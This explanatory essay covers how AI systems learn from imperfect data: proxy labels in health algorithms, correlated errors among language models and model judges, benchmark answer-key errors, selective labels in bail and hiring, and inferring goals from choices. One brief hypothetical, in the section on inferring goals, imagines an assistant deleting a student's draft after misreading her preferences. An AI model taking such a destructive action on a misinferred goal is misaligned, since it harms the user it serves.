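In the first world, training a student on teacher 1 hurts and training one on teacher 2 helps. In the second world, the effects are reversed. The best mixture of the two teachers is five parts teacher 1 to three parts teacher 2 in the first world, and three parts to five in the second. Yet the cases, the teachers' answers and the students' answers are identical in both worlds. Any method that uses only these data must therefore be wrong at least half the time, in at least one of the worlds, about whether training on teacher 1 helps.

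When *u* and *v* are both 1, the correct answer is 1.5 in one world and −1.5 in the other, so a single trusted answer is enough to show which world is the real one. Real problems have more than two possible worlds, and trusted answers have some noise, but Li and Cai prove that a small number of them can still be enough. With *n* trusted answers, the extra error from choosing the wrong mixture of teachers shrinks roughly in proportion to *d*/*n*, where *d* is at most one less than the number of teachers. This rate doesn't depend on the size of the student, so choosing among five teachers can take far fewer trusted answers than training a large student on trusted answers alone.

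Trusted answers chosen at random can still miss rare kinds of case. If 1% of patients have an unusual condition, there is a 37% chance that 100 random checks will include none of them.

The formula for trusted answers holds only for squared error and for a simple class of students whose answers depend linearly on the labels, and Li and Cai tested it only on artificial data. The argument that shared error is invisible does not depend on either restriction. If some amount is added to the truth and subtracted from every source's error, all the answers stay the same.

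### When the label measures the wrong thing

Sources can also share an error because they all record a *proxy*, a measured quantity that stands in for the one that matters. American health systems, for example, run programmes of extra care for patients with complex needs. Places are limited, and many systems fill them using a commercial algorithm that predicts the cost of each patient's care.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients to whom one widely used algorithm had given the same risk score. The algorithm was trained to predict spending, and health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients because access to care is unequal. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those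 receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The problem would have remained even if the algorithm had predicted spending perfectly. Suppose a hospital spends $1,000 a year for each chronic illness a patient has, but only $700 for each if the patient lives far from a clinic. A distant patient with five illnesses costs $3,500 and a nearby patient with four costs $4,000, so an accurate prediction of spending ranks the healthier patient first.

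Extra information can make the choice worse. If the algorithm has only the number of illnesses, its best prediction is an average amount of spending per illness, and it ranks patients correctly. If it also has data on where they live, it predicts spending more accurately but ranks the distant patient too low. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* returns to the health-spending case to examine how the choice of risk factors affects a score when the label is a proxy.

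The researchers reported their findings to the algorithm's manufacturer, which confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth. Together they built a version that predicted a combination of spending and active chronic conditions, which reduced the bias by 86% by one measure. The correction depended on a second measurement of health, because the spending records alone would not have shown that they understated some patients' needs. The new label is probably still imperfect, because a person who rarely sees a doctor will have fewer conditions on record.

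Similar gaps appear when records leave out some cases, or when an AI treats people's choices as a measure of what they want.

### Language models often make the same mistakes

Asking several AI systems from different companies can help catch errors that people's labels share, but only to the extent that the systems make different mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. Among 71 models that had answered 14,042 questions, pairs agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another, mostly harder set of questions, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different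 companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

Some of this overlap may come from errors in the answer key. When the key is wrong, good models will tend to agree on the right answer, and the scoring will count that as a shared mistake. This would affect accurate models the most, because they make the fewest real errors. It is unlikely to explain most of the overlap, since weaker models also agree far more than chance would predict.

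Voting helps little when models share mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but the votes did not show which one.

Researchers often express this overlap as an effective number of independent judges. If *n* judges are equally accurate and *ρ* is the correlation between the errors of any two of them, then

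effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

With no correlation, ten judges count as ten. As *n* grows, the effective number approaches 1/*ρ*. In the drug example, two laboratories are both wrong for 11.1% of patients, compared with the 4% expected if their mistakes were independent, so *ρ* is about 0.44. However many of those laboratories are used, they count as no more than 2.25 independent ones. The formula measures how steady the judges' average error rate is, so it doesn't directly predict the accuracy of their majority vote.

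Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better. The last three rows of the table come from the same 400 pairs of responses.

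| Panel | Judges | Effective number | Average judge right | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models (Kohli) | 9 | 2.2 | 67.5% | 72.0% |
| Small open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 5 | 2.8 | 66% | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 1.4 | 92% | 93.3% |
| Six leading models and the five small ones | 11 | 3.8 | 78% | 91.5% |

If Kohli's nine models had made their mistakes independently, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. The best single model scored 71.8%, and the other eight added almost nothing. More sophisticated vote weighting closed at most 11% of the gap, even with access to the correct answers. The human annotators were equivalent to 5.8 independent ones, so their mistakes overlapped less than the models' mistakes.

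The three leading models in the table were the most accurate and also the least independent. They made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Adding the five small models to a panel of six leading ones raised its effective number from 1.9 to 3.8 and the accuracy of its vote from 90.0% to 91.5%, although the small models were much less accurate individually. A panel of only the three leading models was still more accurate. On a second dataset, where the leading models' advantage was small, the mixed panel of 11 was the most accurate, at 71.3% compared with 68.0% for the three leading models.

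A checker model from another company may therefore make the same mistakes as the model it checks. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that checkers from a different model family shared no fewer errors with the model they checked than checkers from the same family did. The checkers that helped most, whatever their family, were those whose mistakes had overlapped least with that model's, but the paper compared only six combinations.

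Shared judgement also matters when many organisations use AI for the same purpose. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers ranking the same applicants for the same kind of job. Each employer used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of its ranking. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the employers had ranked people at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, but anyone the models misjudged had few other employers to turn to.

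### When a vote among models works

The results are better in mathematics. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had one model produce 12 solutions to each problem and compared ways of choosing between them. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the model's most common answer was right 36.7% of the time. When a panel of four models from different companies solved each problem and voted, the chosen answer was right 56.7% of the time, the most any method could achieve with those 12 solutions.

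The difference from the legal questions lies in how many ways there are to be wrong. Two people who make different slips in a long calculation will rarely end up with the same number, whereas a multiple-choice question may have one especially tempting wrong option. Suppose that four models are all wrong on 20% of questions, and that each wrong answer is the most tempting one half the time. All four then give that same wrong answer on

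0.2 × 0.5⁴ = 0.0125

or about 1% of questions. If each wrong answer is the most tempting one 90% of the time, the figure is 13%.

Liu measured how often all the models agreed on a wrong answer. They never did on the 30 competition problems, but that is too few to rule out a rate of several per cent. They did on 3% of graduate-level science questions and on 14% of a broad set of questions, most of which had ten options. Comparing the models' answers would not reveal these mistakes.

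### Scoring against a faulty answer key

Shared mistakes also distort measurement, because the people who write an answer key can make them too. If 10% of a key is wrong, a system that answers every question correctly scores 90%, while a system that matches the key exactly scores 100%, even though only 90% of its answers are right. Anyone choosing by score would pick the worse system, and a system that learned from the same people who wrote the key could easily have picked up their mistakes.

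Cunningham points out that many AI benchmarks use human labels as the correct answers, so they can't show when machines overtake people. On some questions the human answer is correct by definition, since a sentence means roughly what people take it to mean, and a website's moderation rules mean what its senior staff decide. If a computer appears to beat people on a test with human labels, it may only be more consistent than people, or the test may have compared it with amateurs when experts wrote the answer key.

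Even carefully made tests can contain many errors. FrontierMath is the research group Epoch AI's collection of very difficult mathematics problems. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

SWE-bench Verified tests whether an AI can fix faults in real software by running automatic checks on its code. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of the 138 tasks that models often failed, which make up 27.6% of the benchmark. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of the audited tasks (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark) had checks that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which could have helped them produce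 the specific answers the checks expected.

Looking at the tasks that models fail is an efficient way to find correct answers that the key marks wrong. It won't find checks that accept faulty code, because models pass those tasks.

### How much a model judge can save

Checking a key by hand is slow, so developers often ask one model to mark another's answers. In the study by Kim and colleagues, models used as judges gave too much credit to less accurate models, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake. The judges gave too little credit to more accurate models, whose correct answers they sometimes marked as wrong.

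A judge of this kind can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge has the right answer to 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions and the wrong answer to the other 20. System A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, and system B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. On the other 20 questions, the judge marks correct answers wrong and wrong answers correct, so it gives A 95 points and B 85, although their true scores are 85 and 95. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that the order always reverses in this way when the questions have two possible answers and every system gets right everything that the judge does.

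A small set of trusted answers can correct the judge. The judge marks a very large number of answers, a person checks *n* of them, and the estimate of the system's accuracy is

(average of the judge's marks on the large set) + (average of true mark − judge's mark on the *n* checked answers)

This estimate is right on average however biased the judge is. Its precision depends mainly on *n*, since the second average comes only from the checked answers. Dorner and colleagues show that, for random samples of answers marked right or wrong, the best correction of this kind makes the *n* trusted answers worth at most

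*n* / (1 − *ρ*²)

where *ρ* is now the correlation between the true marks and the judge's marks. They then prove that *ρ*² can't exceed one half if the judge's marks are right no more often than the system's answers. The judge can therefore at best double the value of each trusted answer, even if it marks an unlimited number of answers.

Suppose, for example, that the system answers 90% of questions correctly and that the judge's marks are also right 90% of the time. At best, the judge catches all 10 mistakes in every 100 answers but also rejects 10 correct answers, so half the answers it rejects are correct. Here *ρ*² is 0.44, and 1,000 trusted answers are as useful as 1,800 would be without the judge. If the judge instead misses 5 mistakes and rejects 5 correct answers, 1,000 trusted answers are only as useful as about 1,250.

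In the experiments, using a judge cut the number of trusted answers needed by more than half only when leading models judged a much weaker one. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the system could in principle cut that number by up to a factor of four. That may be realistic where checking an answer is much easier than finding it, as with a completed sudoku. Measuring a new system that is better than any available judge still takes almost as much work as checking its answers by hand.

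Treating several judges' votes as independent also creates false confidence. Hossain and colleagues compared good responses with bad ones in one category of questions. The difference was statistically significant in 79% of samples when they counted every vote as a separate observation, but in 52% when they counted each pair of responses as one observation.

### Consistency checks and where to spend trusted answers

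Some checks can reveal errors without an answer key. If two systems disagree on 30% of yes-or-no questions, one of them must be wrong each time, so their error rates must average at least 15%. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow and a 40% chance of a dry day must have at least one of those numbers wrong. Such checks can prove that errors exist and set a minimum on their number, but not a maximum, because two systems that agree on everything may both be wrong.

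Asking one system the same question repeatedly is an even weaker check. It exposes random mistakes, but a model that has learned something false will usually repeat it. On Liu's competition problems, the model that wrote the 12 solutions did even worse at scoring them, choosing a correct one only 30.0% of the time.

Trusted answers can fill this gap if some of them cover questions on which everyone agrees. Kohli's nine models gave the same answer to 319 of 1,000 questions, and 29 of those answers were wrong. Someone who checked only the disputed questions would have found none of the 29. Checking 50 of the unanimous answers at random would have found four or five on average.

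## Learning from records of past decisions

Courts, employers and hospitals keep records of their decisions and the outcomes, and an AI can train on these without anyone writing labels. But such records usually show outcomes only for the people the decision-maker chose. A court finds out whether a defendant commits another crime before trial only if a judge released that person. A company finds out how well an applicant does the job only if it hired them, and a hospital sees the effects of a drug only in patients who took it. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. Even if every label is correct, the people without labels may differ from the people with them.

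### What the missing outcomes could be

Suppose that judges release 60% of defendants and that 20% of those they release reoffend. If judges released everyone, the rate would depend on the other 40%, about whom the records contain nothing. At one extreme none of them would reoffend, and at the other all of them would:

lowest possible rate = 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12

highest possible rate = 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.52

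The economist Charles Manski developed worst-case bounds of this kind in *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects* (1990). The range from 12% to 52% is exactly as wide as the share of missing outcomes, so more records of the same kind wouldn't narrow it. Narrowing it requires an assumption or a different kind of data. The usual assumption is that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar files, but judges presumably had some reason for detaining them.

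Differences between judges can narrow the range with a weaker assumption. Suppose a court assigns cases at random, so that every judge gets the same mix of defendants. A strict judge has the figures above, while a lenient colleague releases 90% of defendants, of whom 24% reoffend. If the lenient judge had released everyone, the overall rate would have been between 21.6% and 31.6%, depending on how many of the detained 10% would have reoffended. The same range applies to the strict judge's defendants. The people the strict judge released account for 12 of those percentage points, so the 40% detained must account for the remaining 9.6 to 19.6, which means that between 24% and 49% of them would have reoffended. The strict judge was therefore right to consider them riskier on average than the people released, though perhaps only slightly.

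### How inconsistent screeners help an algorithm

In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines*, the economist Bo Cowgill (2019) models an algorithm that learns from biased hiring decisions. In the model, screeners repeatedly choose between two types of candidate for a job interview. Suppose, for example, that Type 1 candidates pass the interview 60% of the time and Type 0 candidates 30% of the time. The screeners are biased towards Type 0, but their mood, the weather or differences between screeners lead them to choose Type 1 a share *q* of the time, where *q* is at most half.

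The records list each candidate's type and whether that candidate passed. They don't distinguish between people who failed the interview and people who never had one. An algorithm that trains on these records therefore learns the following pass rates:

Type 1: *q* × 0.6

Type 0: (1 − *q*) × 0.3

It then chooses whichever type has the higher rate, every time. That is Type 1 only if *q* is more than one third.

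| Share of choices that go to Type 1 (*q*) | Type 1 passes on record | Type 0 passes on record | Screeners' success rate | Algorithm's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 0.2 | 12% | 24% | 36% | 30% |
| 0.4 | 24% | 18% | 42% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 15% | 45% | 60% |

With no inconsistency, the algorithm copies the screeners' bias exactly, so nothing changes. At *q* = 0.2 the algorithm makes results worse, because good candidates got interviews only through the screeners' lapses, and the algorithm has none. At *q* = 0.4 the lapses have produced enough successful Type 1 candidates to outweigh the bias, and the success rate rises from 42% to 60%. Random error in *choices* adds outcomes that would otherwise be missing from the algorithm's data, whereas random error in labels only slows learning. The lapses are in effect an accidental experiment, which ends when the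 algorithm takes over.

The general threshold is *p₀*/(*p₀* + *p₁*), where *p₀* and *p₁* are the two types' pass rates. If Type 1 candidates passed 90% of the time and Type 0 candidates 10%, the screeners would need to choose Type 1 only 10% of the time for the algorithm to choose correctly. With pass rates of 35% and 30%, they would need to do so 46% of the time. The algorithm is therefore best at correcting the most harmful mistakes. In Cowgill's model, a stronger prejudice against Type 1 lowers *q*, so it takes more inconsistency to reach the threshold, though he sometimes writes as if a heavily biased world needed only a little.

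The model implies that experts' records may be worse than novices' for training an algorithm, even if experts make better decisions, because experts tend to be more consistent. It also implies that how often an algorithm matches past decisions is a poor measure of its usefulness. At *q* = 0 the algorithm matches the screeners' choices every time and improves nothing, whereas at *q* = 0.4 it matches only 40% of them but has a much higher success rate.

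If the records show who was interviewed, an algorithm can compare pass rates among interviewed candidates alone, which are 60% for Type 1 and 30% for Type 0 whatever the value of *q*. It would then choose Type 1 at *q* = 0.2 as well, and would succeed 60% of the time instead of 30%. So the harm at *q* = 0.2 comes from counting people who had no interview as failures, which better record-keeping would prevent. The algorithm would learn slowly if Type 1 interviews were very rare, but it would have nothing to learn from only if the screeners were perfectly consistent.

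This repair works only if the screeners' lapses are unrelated to the candidates' quality. If screeners chose Type 1 candidates only after a former colleague had praised them, the 60% would describe an unusually good group, not the type as a whole. The repair also does not work if the interviewers share the screeners' bias. If interviewers wrongly fail half of the Type 1 candidates who deserve to pass, both types have a recorded pass rate of 30%, so the difference between them no longer appears in the records.

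### A hiring experiment

*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) reports a field experiment at a large company that was hiring software engineers. The company had trained an algorithm on four years of applications to predict who would receive a job offer. As in the model, the training data counted applicants who never got an interview as failures. The algorithm used only résumé text, which the screeners could also read.

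Over about a year, the algorithm scored some 40,000 new applicants and approved about 800 whose estimated chance of an offer was at least 10%. A random half of these were guaranteed an interview, and the rest went through the usual human screening. The interviewers didn't know about the experiment.

The screeners interviewed about half of the approved candidates without prompting. The guarantee raised that share by about 30 percentage points, and most of the remaining candidates had already withdrawn. The extra interviews went to people whom the algorithm approved and the screeners would have rejected. Cowgill divided the extra offers by the extra interviews and got a pass rate of 37% for this group, which implies about 11 extra offers for every 100 approved candidates.

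These candidates were 14% more likely to pass than those whom both the algorithm and the screeners chose. They accepted 87% of the offers they received, a higher share than in the comparison group. Once hired, they added and deleted 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more lines of code per day. Lines of code are a crude measure of a programmer's work, but the result doesn't suggest that the algorithm had merely found people who interviewed well.

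The benefits came from candidates without elite degrees, referrals or previous experience. Cowgill attributes these benefits to screeners' inconsistent past judgments of such candidates, as his model predicts. But the section for results on noise is empty in the 2020 draft, so the experiment is better evidence that the algorithm worked than of why it worked. The experiment also provides little evidence about good applicants whom the algorithm scored below 10%, since none of them were guaranteed an interview.

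In the group with guaranteed interviews, screeners learned that the algorithm had approved a candidate and then gave their own rating. Their ratings somewhat predicted who would pass, but added nothing once Cowgill took the algorithm's score into account. The screeners had only the résumé, so they had little information that the algorithm lacked. Judges, by contrast, meet defendants in person and may learn things that are not in the file.

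### Bail and the differences between judges

In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. More than 60% of Americans live in places where statistical risk scores inform these decisions, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025).

The best-known study of whether an algorithm could do better than judges is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues. They used more than 500,000 cases from New York City and trained an algorithm to predict which released defendants would fail to appear in court, the main risk that judges were required to consider under state law. The algorithm used each defendant's age, current charge and criminal record.

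Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with the missing outcomes by comparing judges who get similar cases but differ in strictness. In the imaginary example from earlier, the strict judge releases 60 of every 100 defendants, and 12 of them reoffend. The lenient judge releases 90. The algorithm ranks those 90 by risk, and the researchers pretend to detain the 30 riskiest. If 7 of the remaining 60 reoffended, the algorithm's choices would lead to 5 fewer reoffenders than the strict judge's, with the same number of people detained. The researchers don't have to guess any outcomes, because the lenient judge released all 90.

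In New York, using an algorithm to choose which extra defendants to detain prevented more missed court appearances than the stricter judges' own choices did. Judges also released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the algorithm rated riskiest, and more than half of those released missed court.

Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that an algorithm making every decision could cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing failures to appear. These figures require a stronger assumption than the comparison between judges, because an algorithm that re-ranks everyone will release some people whom judges detained. The researchers estimated those people's outcomes from the outcomes of released defendants with similar files.

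Judges may have detained some people for good reasons that the file doesn't mention. Kleinberg and colleagues found signs that judges' responses to unrecorded information were mostly noise. A second model, trained only to predict the judges' decisions, did better than the judges, much as Goldberg's formulas had beaten the psychologists they copied. This result describes judges on average, so some could still have useful private knowledge. The comparison between judges can't settle whether they had good unrecorded reasons to detain people, because it starts with people whom a lenient judge released. It can test whether an algorithm is good at choosing whom else to detain, but not whether it could safely release people whom even lenient judges kept in jail.

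A judge may also have goals that the algorithm's score leaves out. For example, a judge might accept a somewhat higher risk of a missed court date to release a single parent with a steady job. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that an algorithm could reduce several kinds of crime and racial disparities at the same time, but no list of outcomes can cover everything a judge might reasonably consider.

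The gains are also simulated, on the assumption that the algorithm's ranking decides who goes free. In practice judges can ignore the ranking. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that a Kentucky law requiring judges to consider risk scores led to only a small rise in releases, which faded as judges returned to their old habits. New Jersey introduced a risk algorithm in 2017 and its jail population fell sharply, but Liu and colleagues warn that the effects of such tools are hard to separate from those of wider reforms made at the same time.

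### Separating mistakes from unusual goals

Ashesh Rambachan's *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2024) gives a way to tell whether a judge is making mistakes or just has private information and different priorities. A judge who predicts accurately and cares about risk should release people below some risk threshold and detain those above it. The threshold may vary with characteristics that matter to the judge apart from risk, such as the defendant's age. But among defendants with the same such characteristics, those the judge releases should never be riskier on average than those the judge detains.

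Suppose a judge releases some defendants who have missed court before, and 40% of them miss it again. The same judge detains some defendants with an old drug conviction, and bounds like those above imply that at most 30% of them would have missed court if released. If the judge cares about these facts only as signs of risk, no single tolerance for risk explains both decisions. To have released the first group, the judge must accept a risk of at least 40%, so the judge should also have released many of the second group. Private information can't explain the pattern either, since it would only help the judge sort people correctly within each group.

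Rambachan applied this test to New York and estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic prediction mistakes. In his simulations, letting an algorithm make the decisions where these mistakes occurred improved on the existing system. The test can miss judges who predict badly, because bad predictions don't always produce such a clear contradiction. But it also depends on the researcher knowing which facts the judge cares about for their own sake. For example, judges who think drug offenders deserve to wait in jail regardless of risk may seem to be predicting badly when they are applying a harsh policy.

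### What judges see that the file omits

An algorithm that lacks some of the judge's evidence has a higher Bayes risk than the judge, and selective labels can add to its errors. Suppose that half of the defendants with long criminal records have relatives in court who promise to look after them. If released, 10% of those with this support would reoffend, as would 50% of those without it, so the average is 30%. The judge releases only the long-record defendants who have support. The judge also releases all defendants with short records, 20% of whom reoffend.

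The file doesn't mention relatives. An algorithm trained on released defendants therefore finds that 10% of people with long criminal records reoffend, compared with 20% of people with short ones, and treats a long record as a sign of lower risk. If it released everyone with a long record, 30% of them would reoffend, three times the predicted rate. More decisions by the same judge would only increase the algorithm's confidence in its prediction. Decisions by a second judge who released people without regard to their families would reveal the mistake, so here too human inconsistency helps the algorithm.

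In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied how much private information judges have, using a court where judges see an algorithm's recommendation and can override it. They compared the results of each judge's overrides with what the algorithm would have achieved alone, and used differences between judges to estimate unobserved outcomes.

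Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm would have when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random choices. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Angelova and colleagues found signs that these judges made more use of relevant information from outside the file and were less likely to overreact to striking events.

Judges can have useful private information, but most lose more through noise and bias than they gain from it. A court that banned overrides would improve most decisions but lose the benefit of what its best judges know. It would do better to measure each judge's overrides and let those with a good record keep making them, although it may take a great many cases to tell a judge's skill from luck.

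### When a person's overlapping information still helps

Much of what a person knows about a case is also in the AI's data. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) worked out when a person should still take part in the decision despite this overlap. In their model, a person and an AI each average clues drawn from a common pool, and the overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. A person who knew exactly how their own information was related to the AI's would always improve on the AI. But people often take an AI's agreement as independent confirmation and so count the shared clues twice.

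Suppose the expected squared error is 1 for someone with no clues and 0.5 for the person alone. Let *a* be the precision of the AI's information relative to the person's, and *λ* the overlap. If the person counts shared clues twice, the expected squared error after hearing the AI's advice is

1/(2 + *a*) + 2*λa*/(2 + *a*)²

The first term is the error there would be if the two sources were independent. The second is the error added by their overlap. The table shows the total error when the person already has 60% of the AI's clues.

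| AI's precision relative to the person's | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI, counting shared clues twice | Person with AI, combining correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.504 | 0.492 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.444 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.433 | 0.397 |

A weak AI makes this person's decisions slightly worse, because its advice mostly repeats what the person already knows and makes them too confident in it. When the AI is as good as the person, the two together do better than either alone. When the AI is stronger, the two together do worse than the AI alone. Even perfect use of both sources would then reduce the error only from 0.400 to 0.397, because the person knows little that the AI doesn't.

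Amin and colleagues show that when the overlap is below one half, the AI's advice helps even someone who counts shared clues twice. Above one half, the advice helps only if the AI is strong enough. Above a higher threshold, 75% in this example, it is always better to let either the person or the AI decide alone. These results describe one kind of human mistake in a very simple setting, and people might learn to correct it. But they suggest that a judge's time is better spent finding out what the file omits than rereading it.

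People usually don't know how good an AI's advice is, which makes it harder to combine with their own judgement. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, asked when they can still be sure of benefiting from it. Giving the advice a little weight is certain to help on average if the AI's predictions are at least somewhat related to the truth and its errors tend to go in the opposite direction from the person's. If their errors tend to go in the same direction, the benefit is guaranteed only if the AI is good enough, or the person's own information noisy enough, to make up for it.

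Byun and Wilder compared people's errors with those of GPT-5 models. The correlation was 0.22 when both predicted the results of social-science experiments and 0.96 on ForecastBench questions. The 0.96 probably exaggerates how alike their reasoning is, because when an unlikely event happens, everyone who gave it a low probability makes a similar error, however they reached their forecasts. The human forecasts in these data had an average squared error of 0.51. If that is an ordinary Brier score, it is about twice what always answering 50% would produce, so the data may be unusual.

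Asking the model to argue against the obvious answer changed the correlation on the social-science experiments from 0.22 to −0.34. Combining its predictions with people's then gave about 6% less error than the best use of the human predictions alone. No other prompt made the correlation negative on either set of questions.

A person also has to understand which past decisions lie behind a prediction. *2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who learns that a model expects a cancer patient to live for two months. If the patients in the training data had little treatment, aggressive treatment might give this patient much longer. If they had the strongest treatment available, it may be kinder to offer only comfort. In the paper's simulations, a single wrong starting belief could lead a perfectly rational doctor to make worse decisions with the model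 than without it.

### Why millions of answers can be worth a few hundred

People can also select themselves into a dataset, for example by choosing to answer a survey or post a review. In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data* (2018), the statistician Xiao-Li Meng gave an exact formula for the resulting error:

sample average − population average = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *σ*

Here *f* is the share of the population in the sample, *σ* is the standard deviation of the answers across the population, and *ρ* is the correlation between a person's answer and whether that person is in the sample. The formula is an algebraic identity, so it holds for every sample. In a random sample, *ρ* is close to zero and shrinks as the population grows, but it need not shrink when people choose whether to take part.

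Meng's example is the 2016 American presidential election. He estimated from survey data that the correlation between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it in a survey was about −0.005. That seems negligible. In a population split evenly between supporters and opponents, it would mean that 0.95% of supporters answered and 1.05% of opponents did. But if 1% of the electorate answers, which is about 2.3 million people, the error is

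−0.005 × √(0.99/0.01) × 0.5 = −0.025

The survey would put Trump's support 2.5 percentage points too low. A random sample of 400 people has a typical error of the same size, 0.5/√400 = 0.025, so the 2.3 million answers are about as accurate as 400 random ones. Anyone who treated them as a random sample would report a margin of error of less than a tenth of a percentage point, far smaller than the actual error.

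In general, the number of random answers that a self-selected sample is worth is approximately

*f*/(1 − *f*) × 1/*ρ*²

This depends on the share of the population that answers, not on the number of people who answer. In a country with ten times as many voters, matching 400 random answers would take 23 million answers with the same correlation.

The formula also applies to records in which someone else did the selecting. In the earlier example, judges release 60% of defendants, and 20% of those released reoffend. If 30% of the detained defendants would have reoffended, the rate under releasing everyone would be 24%, which is 4 percentage points higher than the records show. Releasing about 114 defendants chosen at random would give an estimate as accurate as the court's ordinary records, whether it has a thousand of them or a million. Adjusting for the information in defendants' files can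 reduce the error, but only to the extent that the files explain why the judges detained those people.

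## Inferring goals from imperfect choices

An AI assistant that books travel or manages money for someone needs to know what she wants, but it may have little information besides her past choices. Her goals are then the unknown state, and her choices are the evidence. If the assistant assumes that every choice was exactly what she wanted, it will repeat her mistakes. To choose better than she does, it has to work out which of her choices were mistakes.

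*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still finishes late. Most people would conclude that she underestimated the work. But her behaviour also fits a student who overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later, or one who enjoys writing through the night. An assistant acting on the last explanation might delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

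### The noisy-choice model

Most methods of inferring goals assume that people usually pick the option they value more, but sometimes slip. Let Δ be how much more a person values option A than option B, and let β be how carefully she chooses. In the standard model, which researchers call Boltzmann rationality,

Pr(she picks A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ))

When β is zero she chooses at random, and as β grows she picks the better option almost every time.

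Suppose a woman tells her assistant each morning to book either a train or a taxi, and she chooses the train 73% of the time. This means βΔ = 1. She may have a weak preference for the train and choose fairly carefully (Δ = 1, β = 1), or have a strong preference and choose carelessly (Δ = 10, β = 0.1). With more mornings of data, the assistant could estimate the 73% more precisely, but it still couldn't tell which explanation is right.

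The assistant can still rank her options. If she picks the train over the bus 88% of the time, βΔ is 2 for that pair, compared with 1 for the train and the taxi. Provided that she is equally careful in both choices, the train's advantage over the bus is twice its advantage over the taxi. Not knowing the scale of her preferences matters when the assistant has to weigh them against something else, such as another passenger's wishes.

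Even the ranking depends on an assumption about her mistakes. Suppose that on 73% of mornings the train seems better to her by 1 unit, and on the other 27% the taxi seems better by 10. Her average impression is

0.73 × 1 − 0.27 × 10 = −1.97

If her impressions are right on average, the taxi is better by about 2 units, even though she usually takes the train. The standard model rules this out by assuming that errors are equally likely in either direction. *Time will tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) shows that response times can replace such assumptions. People tend to decide faster when one option seems much better, so she would probably choose the train slowly and the taxi quickly.

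### Why behaviour doesn't settle the goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation. They divide the person into a goal *R* and a *planner* *p*, which turns the goal into behaviour and contains all her skill and biases. The observer sees only the behaviour, *p*(*R*). A planner can produce the same behaviour whatever the goal is, so for any behaviour and any goal, some planner produces that behaviour from that goal. Even perfect knowledge of her behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any goal.

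Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the explanation, and find that three absurd explanations are among the simplest:

- She has no goals and just behaves this way.
- Her goal is to do exactly what she does, and she always succeeds.
- Her goal is to avoid doing exactly what she does, and she always fails.

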